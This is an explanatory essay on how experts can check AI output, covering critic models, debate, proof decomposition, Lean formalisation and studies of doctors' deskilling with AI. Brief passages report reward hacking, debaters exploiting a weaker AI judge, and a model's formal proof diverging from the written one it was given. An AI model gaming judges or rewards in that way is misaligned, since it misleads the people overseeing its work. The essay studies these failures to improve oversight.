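To illustrate the choice, suppose 100 programs each contain one serious bug, and a programmer takes three minutes to investigate each comment.

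| Critic's setting | Comments | Real bugs found | False or trivial comments | Programmer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 200 | 60 | 140 | 10 hours |
| Thorough | 500 | 80 | 420 | 25 hours |

The thorough setting finds 20 more bugs, but each one takes 45 minutes, almost as long as the contractors spent reviewing a whole example. That may be too long for a program that sorts photos, but it is well worth the time for one that controls an insulin pump.

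Contractors who started from the critic's comments often deleted some but less often added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented or trivial flaws than the critic's. Jain and colleagues point out that these teams did no better than the AI alone. That is true of the number of bugs they caught, but the teams' reviews were more useful because they reported fewer false bugs.

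Filtering comments this way takes expertise, because someone who can't program has to accept or reject a claim about folder names without testing it. The experiment also used short pieces of code. A fault that depends on several distant parts of a large program is harder to point out and confirm.

### Debate before a judge

A judge who can't test a critic's claims may assess them better if another model has an incentive to attack them. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Debate works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

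*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when only the debaters could see the text. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

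Experts may lack the time to read all the material or the ability to judge it. A doctor with no time to read a 500-page record is like a debate judge who can't see the text, because debaters can point both of them to the relevant passages. A mathematician can have an AI's whole proof in front of her and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments in which 507 non-experts, recruited online, judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. They did not give the debaters a hidden text. In one debate, two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

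| What participants read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant. It looks large partly because that group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right after the debate, which is not clearly better than guessing. Still, accuracy rose in all three groups that read a debate, so a modest benefit is plausible.

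Combining the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy. Confidence also helped identify correct judgments, since those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An organisation could accept those judgments and send the rest to someone else, but about one in four of the accepted judgments would be wrong, which is far too many for most professional work.

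The single adviser's poor result matters because an expert who questions one chatbot is in much the same position. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2024 study in which researchers told each adviser which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. Judges still agreed more often with stronger advisers, so they became less accurate as the advisers improved.

Experts might judge debates better than Carro and colleagues' participants, because they can compare the arguments with what they know. They might also be harder to persuade when their first answer is wrong. Participants who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more from a debate, though this difference could be due to chance.

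Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI doesn't reliably work. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

Developers can also train models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies, and a judge gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues report that, compared with standard training on AI feedback, this reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks without doing the task properly. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made answers to maths problems more accurate, but the debaters learned to exploit an AI judge weaker than themselves.

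A method that works today may not work on a more capable model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how Engels and colleagues (2025) tested oversight in four games. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Dividing a claim into parts

A judge's task is easier if she can divide a hard claim into smaller ones that a person or a program can check. The smaller claims must together imply the original one, and someone has to check that too. In an experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, for example, a model split conversations by topic, but people's answers about each topic did not help reveal deception.

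Small risks also add up. Suppose a claim has 16 parts, each with a 1% chance of containing an error that the checker misses. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 16 parts are sound is

0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85%

If each part has a 5% chance of a missed error, the result falls to 44%. Decomposition is therefore most useful when the checks are almost perfect, as exact computer calculations can be.

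*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes a proof that relied on such calculations. AdaBoost is a machine-learning method that combines many crude rules into a more accurate one. After each round, it gives more weight to the examples that the latest rule got wrong. In 2012, three researchers asked whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. The paper constructs a set of 2,500 examples for which they never do.

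The construction joins two small problems, and AdaBoost repeatedly selects one or the other. In the long run, it selects the first about 40.26% of the time. The exact share is irrational, so it can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. A repeating pattern would produce such a fraction, like two selections in every five, so the pattern of selections never repeats, and neither do the weights.

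GPT-5.4 Pro produced the key arguments, while Claude Opus 4.6 criticised its attempts and suggested new directions. People chose which directions to follow and pushed for a counterexample after several attempts at a proof had failed. The construction took about two weeks and more than 100 queries. Verifying it took over a month, mainly because the AI's presentation had gaps and ambiguities. The models' critiques reduced false claims of success but missed some errors.

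A program checked 16 finite parts of the proof using exact arithmetic, so rounding could not hide a mistake. One part covered the first 140 rounds of AdaBoost. A second program rechecked the main inequalities, but both programs follow the same mathematical description and share some code. If the description is wrong, the same mistake could pass both checks. The paper therefore lists each of the 16 statements beside the step of the proof that uses it, so a reader can see whether the program checked what that step requires.

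The rest of the proof, including the explanation of why the 16 results lead to the conclusion, is in ordinary mathematical prose that people had to check themselves. Wang considers checking the proof far less work than finding it, since the problem had been open for nearly 15 years. Without a comparison group, the project can't show how much time AI saved, but it does show that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

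### When software checks every step

Software can check the whole argument if someone writes it in a formal language. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. A mathematician can then know that the formal theorem is true without following the proof, but she still has to check that the theorem matches the claim she had in mind.

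Suppose an expert wants to prove that a program sorts any list of numbers, but her formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this condition, and Lean would accept a valid proof of it. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Someone who understands sorting will notice the omission, but Lean can't detect it because it only checks whether the proof establishes the statement as written.

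In Lean's own public benchmark, the organisers review new problems before adding them, and software checks the submitted solutions automatically.

AI has made formal proofs much faster to produce. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company's model took 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalising the 166-page paper by hand would take 132,800 hours, assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook. Even if his estimate is 100 times too high, the model was still much faster.

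A valid formal proof doesn't establish that the written proof beside it is right, because the AI may have changed the argument while translating it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

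This is wrong, since at x = 0 it equals −1 while the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation instead:

(x − 1)²(x + 1)

Neither factor in this version can be negative when x is at least −1, and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true, but anyone who assumed Lean had also checked the written argument would believe its false factorisation.

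Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In one step, the bound claimed in the paper depends on four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

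Lean has not checked the paper's stronger bound, so a mathematician who wants to use it in her own work has to verify it herself or rely on the weaker version. The mismatch makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

### Proofs with and without a formal check

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. A mathematician can establish that one of these results is true by checking its formal statement and definitions and running the code. For the other results, she has to check the whole argument.

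OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. The proof checker Lean would reject a proof that relied on such a step, but a written proof could still contain the error if the formal version took a different route.

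Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 other manuscripts and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected about 2% of the manuscripts. This is a poor estimate of the error rate, because some revisions were minor and mathematicians could not read most of the material in a day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

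Formal checks may also be scarce in a particular expert's field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his work in number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

OpenAI had formalised all the results in a smaller release in August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results, each with a proof that a machine can recheck, and 249 pages of accompanying text. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that an AI generated the arguments, and that the company's staff helped to formalise them and take responsibility for their correctness. A reader can check whether the results are true much faster than she can read the text, but she has to read the explanations to learn why. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important.

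### What still needs an expert?

Once someone has a correct formal statement, anyone can check its proof by running software, even without mathematical expertise. An expert's effort is better spent on the statement, the definitions and the parts of the written argument that she wants to reuse. This is usually less work than checking every step, but it can still require years of training in the subject.

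When there is no formal proof, experts remain the main safeguard. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about attempts at ten specialised research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Experts can also become the bottleneck. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it, so other mathematicians could not help check it in the meantime.

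Critics could help such a committee by pointing to suspicious steps, because experts can investigate a specific objection without accepting the critic's overall verdict. A critic's failure to find errors is much weaker evidence, since the models in the AdaBoost project also missed errors. A debate could test an objection by having another model answer it, but no experiment described here examined whether this helps experts check a research proof.

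Formal methods have uses outside mathematics, such as Cook's example of proving that a set of security policies is consistent. A hospital could use formal methods to prove that its software warns a doctor whenever a patient's medicines list contains both apixaban and ibuprofen. Even if the proof is correct, the doctor would get no warning about a patient who takes both drugs but whose list leaves out the ibuprofen.

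## Do experienced professionals lose skill after working with AI?

An expert who checks an AI's work has to be able to do some of that work herself. If relying on the AI weakens this ability, her checks get worse too. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

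People have worried about experienced professionals losing skill after working with AI far more often than they have measured it, and most of the measurements come from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on the bowel's lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI systems draw a box around suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Hospitals can switch the boxes off, which lets researchers see how well doctors do without them.

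### Polish doctors on days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in November and December 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

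The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI from the three months before its introduction with colonoscopies without AI from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate:

detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer / all colonoscopies

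Higher adenoma detection rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. But a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, and the rate doesn't show how many adenomas the doctor missed, because nobody knows how many the patients had.

| | Before AI | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma or cancer | 226 | 145 | 186 |
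| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

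The study found no sign of harm to patients. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) per colonoscopy as before, and they found eight cancers after AI was introduced, compared with six before. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique explains that cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small polyps. But these numbers are too small to rule out harm.

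### What else could explain the fall?

All 19 doctors received the AI, so the study had no comparison group working without it. Other things also changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from the waiting list. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired.

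The researchers had no data on withdrawal time (how long a doctor inspects the bowel while pulling the camera back), which would show whether the doctors hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because withdrawal time can strongly affect detection.

The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Their median age was 59, down from 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. Age can't account for the whole drop, since the share of older patients would have had to fall by almost 30 percentage points. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the records lack a reason for the examination in about 40% of the later cases, and patients from a waiting list may differ in ways that age and sex don't capture.

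With AI, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same system raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the earlier rate to about 34%.

The data fit two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been rushed every day. Either could explain an adenoma detection rate of 22.4% without AI and a slightly higher one with it, even if no doctor had lost any skill. Alternatively, the doctors may have begun to search less carefully on all days, with AI making up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something like this when they argue that randomised trials may exaggerate AI's benefit, because doctors who normally use AI may do worse than usual in the comparison group.

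Chance probably made the drop look more uneven across centres than it was. The centre that started at 39.7% fell by 12.1 points, while the two that started near 22% fell by only 0.8 and 3.8 points. Siddique concludes that the best performers slipped most. But a centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck, and the researchers acknowledge that its rate would tend to fall back anyway. Luck can explain differences between centres, but not why the combined rate for all four fell.

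The authors told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", but in their reply to published letters they were more cautious and called the study hypothesis-generating. Sánchez likewise describes it as a signal that needs further testing. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but AI is only one of several plausible causes.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI had gone

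*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies during the trial.

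The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The doctors estimated each polyp's size by visually comparing it with an instrument of known size.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Between the first and last phases, the data are consistent with a change ranging from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2.5.

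The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. Afterwards, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start, after adjusting for which doctor performed each colonoscopy (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their unadjusted rate in this last phase, 36.3%, was between their starting rate and their rate with AI, possibly because three of the seven doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in that phase.

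Pedersen and colleagues also label individual doctors "deskilled" or "upskilled" according to whether their rates fell or rose. Rates fell for three of the six experienced doctors and rose for the other three, which is what chance alone would tend to produce. Even the largest fall among them, from 36.1% to 28.5%, could be due to chance.

The Polish and Norwegian results seem to conflict, but the studies tested different things.

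| | Polish study | Norwegian trial, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor | About 39 in the analysis | About 181 |
| When doctors worked without AI | On alternate days or periods, while AI was in use | After the AI had gone |
| Colonoscopies compared | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
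| Chance of detecting a six-point fall | About 75% | About 89% |

The last row comes from a simple calculation that treats every colonoscopy as independent. By this calculation, the Norwegian trial would probably have detected a six-point fall among experienced doctors, but had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. For the less experienced doctors, the chance of detecting even a six-point fall was about 60%. Pedersen and colleagues had planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a five-point rise, but that number gives only about an even chance of doing so.

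The difference in what the studies counted as a find may matter more. AI mainly helps doctors find small adenomas. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, with most of the gain in adenomas under 10 millimetres. If doctors who are used to AI stop looking hard for the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would miss much of the decline, and both results could be right. The Polish data are consistent with this, since doctors found adenomas in fewer patients while the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same.

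Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when researchers measured their unaided detection, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore disappear after doctors stop using AI.

It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI. Their detection did not improve while it was on, and the researchers suggest that these doctors may have been reluctant to use it. A doctor who ignores the boxes has little reason to search less carefully when they disappear, so the trial is weaker evidence about doctors who do depend on them.

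### Three years of alternating in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Fifty-three doctors took part, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it throughout. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

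They followed performance with a cumulative sum, which in its simplest form is

running total = sum of (result − expected rate)

The result of each colonoscopy is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 if she doesn't. If the expected rate is 25%, finding an adenoma adds 0.75 to the running total and not finding one subtracts 0.25. The total stays roughly level while the doctor performs as expected, and trends downwards if her detection rate drops and stays lower.

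Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced continued to improve in the rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no clear improvement or decline in those rooms.

The Japanese doctors switched between working with and without AI for three years, so these results don't fit easily with the idea that unaided detection suffers as long as doctors keep switching. A brief early dip followed by a recovery would fit both this study and the Polish one, but nobody has demonstrated such a dip.

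The study can't rule out a small loss either. Doctors may improve over three years through practice alone, and this could hide a loss caused by AI. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it couldn't measure that improvement separately. In his *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura himself says the findings should be treated with caution. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial, points out that the research team included developers of the AI system.

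The letter he was replying to, Henry and East's *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern, that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. For high-grade adenomas, the difference is small when counted per patient, at 79 without AI and 72 with it. The published percentages differ more, apparently because they are shares of all the growths found, and doctors found many more small growths with AI.

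Okumura replies that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI is unlikely to have made doctors overlook them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed. That is plausible, but the letter's point about measurement is fair, since a doctor's detection rate can rise while she pays less attention to what matters most.

### Lost ability or less effort?

If working with AI did lower the Polish doctors' detection of adenomas, they may have become worse at recognising them, or they may have kept their skill but searched less carefully. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* reports that Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, acknowledged that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less or performed the examination differently. The team did not test whether the fall was reversible.

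The distinction becomes clearer if the search is divided into steps:

chance of finding a polyp = chance it comes into view × chance the doctor notices it × chance she recognises it

If the chances that a polyp comes into view, that she notices it and that she recognizes it are each 90%, she finds 73% of polyps. If any one of them drops to 71%, she finds about 58%, which is about a fifth fewer and similar to the relative fall in Poland. The detection rate would be the same whichever chance dropped, but only a decline in recognition is clearly a loss of knowledge. Whether a polyp comes into view depends on how thoroughly she moves and cleans the bowel, and whether she notices it depends partly on how attentively she watches the screen.

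The speed of the fall suggests that the doctors were making less effort. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI, and cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

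They also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when AI was on. In the published letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov interpret this as doctors waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. But the experiment measured the AI's effect while it was on, so it doesn't show that doctors keep the habit when it's off.

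van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, propose a more favourable explanation. Doctors who can count on AI to spot polyps may put more effort into bringing every part of the bowel into view and deciding what to do about what they find. The authors call this skill reallocation. It could help patients while the AI is on, but on days without AI, nobody takes over the noticing that the doctor has practised less.

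Researchers could separate these explanations with data that none of the three studies reports in enough detail.

| What to measure without AI | If ability has declined | If effort has declined |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal time and how much of the bowel the doctor inspects | May stay the same | Probably fall |
| Where she looks when a missed polyp is on the screen | She looks at it and dismisses it | She often doesn't look at it |
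| Her score on a set of test videos, when she knows it is a test | Falls | Holds steady |
| Her detection after the AI has gone for good | Recovers slowly, with practice | Recovers quickly |

No single row would show whether a doctor has lost skill or changed her habits. A doctor who doesn't look at a polyp may have forgotten where to look, and even one who knows she is being tested may be out of the habit of searching. Test videos also leave out the physical part of the examination. But if a doctor scores as well as before on the videos and finds fewer adenomas in her patients, she has probably changed how she works rather than lost the ability to recognise them.

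On this reasoning, the Norwegian result is some evidence against a lasting loss of ability. The experienced doctors had used AI for an average of about 181 colonoscopies, and after they stopped using it they performed about as well as they had before. But the result can't show that a temporary loss occurred, because the trial did not measure unaided detection during the AI phase.

### Accountants and pilots

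In 2018, information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of a group of accountants who had worked for more than a decade with an automated system that did not use AI. Scientific American reports that when the accountants no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a clearer case of lost ability, because paying closer attention can't make up for forgetting a procedure.

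The accountants had left these tasks to software for years, while the Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. This suggests that the risk depends on how long and how completely people stop doing a task. But this is one group of accountants, and their work is very different from colonoscopy, so the comparison doesn't show how long people must rely on software, or for what share of their work, before they lose skill.

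Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to the letters, cite *Flying the needles* (2016) by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. Rosenbluth writes in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that pilots receive special training partly because of this problem. Manual flying requires practised movements as well as judgment, so it is more like steering a colonoscope than checking a drafted letter.

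None of this evidence concerns professionals who have spent years correcting text, code or analyses written by a language model. Short experiments with novices and students show how well people learn a task, not whether experts keep their skills.

### Does regular practice without AI help?

The most common proposal for preserving skill is for professionals to work without AI at set times. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend doing so in routine work or in simulations. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees, along with formal competence tests, and Siddique recommends it for experienced doctors. The proposal is sensible, but none of them cites a trial showing that it works. Yuichi Mori, who took part in the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

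The Polish results are a reason to doubt that scheduled practice without AI would prevent skill loss. After the AI arrived, doctors still performed 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, far more than any practice schedule is likely to require. If AI caused the fall in detection, this unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked without AI about half of the time, but their performance did not decline, so the amount of unaided work can't be the only factor.

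Feedback might make unaided practice more useful. A doctor who misses an adenoma on a day without AI usually doesn't find out, so she can repeat the mistake. A hospital could run the AI where she can't see it and afterwards show her the spots it marked that she passed over. She could then decide which were polyps and which were false alarms. This would also make it harder to put little effort into the unaided sessions, but nobody has shown that such feedback works.

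Practice sessions without AI can lead doctors to miss adenomas. If AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, as in the trial that Sánchez describes, then working without it one day in five would mean finding adenomas in about three fewer of every 100 patients. Simulations avoid this risk. Unaided work may not harm patients when their doctors are like the experienced Norwegians, who found no more polyps with AI than without it.

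van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate measures, but one doctor's detection rate is too noisy to reveal a decline quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 and 34.

As with planted errors, pooling results across a department would be faster. For individuals, a set of recorded examinations with known polyps would be more practical, because every doctor would see the same cases and the hospital would know which polyps each one missed. Since such a test measures what a doctor can do when she is trying, the hospital would still need withdrawal times or unannounced checks to find out how hard she tries on an ordinary day.

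The right remedy therefore depends on what has declined. Practice suits a doctor who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like. If she still knows but has started to rush, practicing at the same pace won't help, but feedback on how thoroughly she inspects the bowel might. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest cognitive forcing, but the experiments on it have measured decisions made with AI, not whether people keep their skills.

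To test any of these remedies, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to groups, because the doctors' skill is what may change. One group could always use AI, a second could use AI but also have regular unaided sessions with feedback, and a third could work without AI throughout. All would take the same unaided tests before, during and after the trial.

### Which skills can experts afford to lose?

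Not every lost skill is a problem. Robert Wachter, a physician quoted by Rosenbluth, points out that many doctors today would struggle to examine a patient's heart and lungs without a stethoscope, which eighteenth-century doctors had to do. Rinta-Kahila gives the example of satellite navigation, which has weakened people's ability to find their own way. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that letting a skill go is not harmful in itself, as long as people can still recognise when the automation misleads them and respond.

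Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote a commentary on the Polish study, replies that AI differs from such tools because people must supervise it for as long as it is in use. Developers train a system on data from a particular time, and it may perform worse as patients and equipment change. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre, adds that a cyber-attack or computer failure could suddenly leave doctors without AI.

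How much a lost skill matters depends on how well the AI is working. Suppose a doctor examines every spot that the AI marks and finds some share of the polyps that it leaves unmarked:

share of polyps found = share the AI marks + share it leaves unmarked × share of those the doctor finds

The table compares a doctor who finds 70% of unmarked polyps with one whose skill has slipped to 55%.

| The AI's condition | Polyps the AI marks | Skilled doctor finds in total | Doctor with reduced skill finds in total | Difference in points |
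|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working well | 90% | 97% | 95.5% | 1.5 |
| Worse after a change of equipment | 60% | 88% | 82% | 6 |
| Switched off | 0% | 70% | 55% | 15 |

The example is simplified. It ignores false alarms, and the polyps that an AI misses may also be hard for doctors to find. But it shows why a hospital could overlook a doctor's loss of skill for years. While the AI works well, the loss lowers the pair's detection rate by only 1.5 points, and the pair still finds more polyps than the skilled doctor would alone. This reduction grows as the AI gets worse, and the doctor with reduced skill is also less likely to notice the AI getting worse, because she finds fewer of the polyps it misses.

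An expert can more safely give up a skill that she doesn't need for checking the AI or taking over when it fails. A doctor who edits AI-drafted discharge letters may become slower at writing them from scratch without putting patients at risk. But if she also becomes worse at noticing that a letter leaves out a kidney test, she has lost skill that she needs to check the drafts.

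## What do people learn while working with AI?

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies learned to find polyps long before they had AI. A trainee who uses AI from her first day may never build that skill. Her hospital will still need her to check the AI's work after her older colleagues retire.

To improve at a task, people generally have to produce their own answers, find out whether those answers were right, and work out why any were wrong. In psychology, outcome feedback means showing people the right answer after each case. Berger and colleagues explain that it helps people judge their own accuracy and the AI's, as long as the feedback is accurate and prompt and the cases contain clues to the answer. A weather forecaster gets this feedback every day, but a doctor who approves a discharge letter may never hear that it left out a test.

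| What learning needs | When a trainee writes a letter | When she checks an AI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Producing an answer | She decides what the letter should contain | The draft has already decided, unless she forms a view first |
| Diagnosing an error | She works out why she made a mistake | She works out why the draft is wrong, if she notices |
| Outcome feedback | Her supervisor may correct the letter | Her supervisor may assume that a checked draft needs no correction |

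Suppose a trainee writes 40 letters a week and her supervisor corrects mistakes in eight of them. Now suppose she checks 40 AI drafts instead, and two contain an error. If she catches one and nobody tells her about the other, she has only one error to learn from, and it isn't her own. A more accurate AI would give her even fewer errors to learn from.

Checking an AI's draft could teach a doctor something, because a good draft is a worked example and may include a treatment she didn't know. Experiments on whether people learn this way have had mixed results, and most tested people doing a task with an AI's help rather than checking its finished work.

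### Engineers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers, most of them junior, 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a Python library they had not used before. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to have an AI assistant, which could write the correct code on request. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

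The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The AI group learned less without clearly saving time, since it finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked engineers to find and diagnose faults in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors during the task, including misunderstandings of the concepts on the quiz, and had to fix them alone. Anthropic suggests that working through these errors taught them to debug. This is plausible, but the trial did not vary the number of errors separately from AI access.

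The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted engineers by how they had used the AI.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
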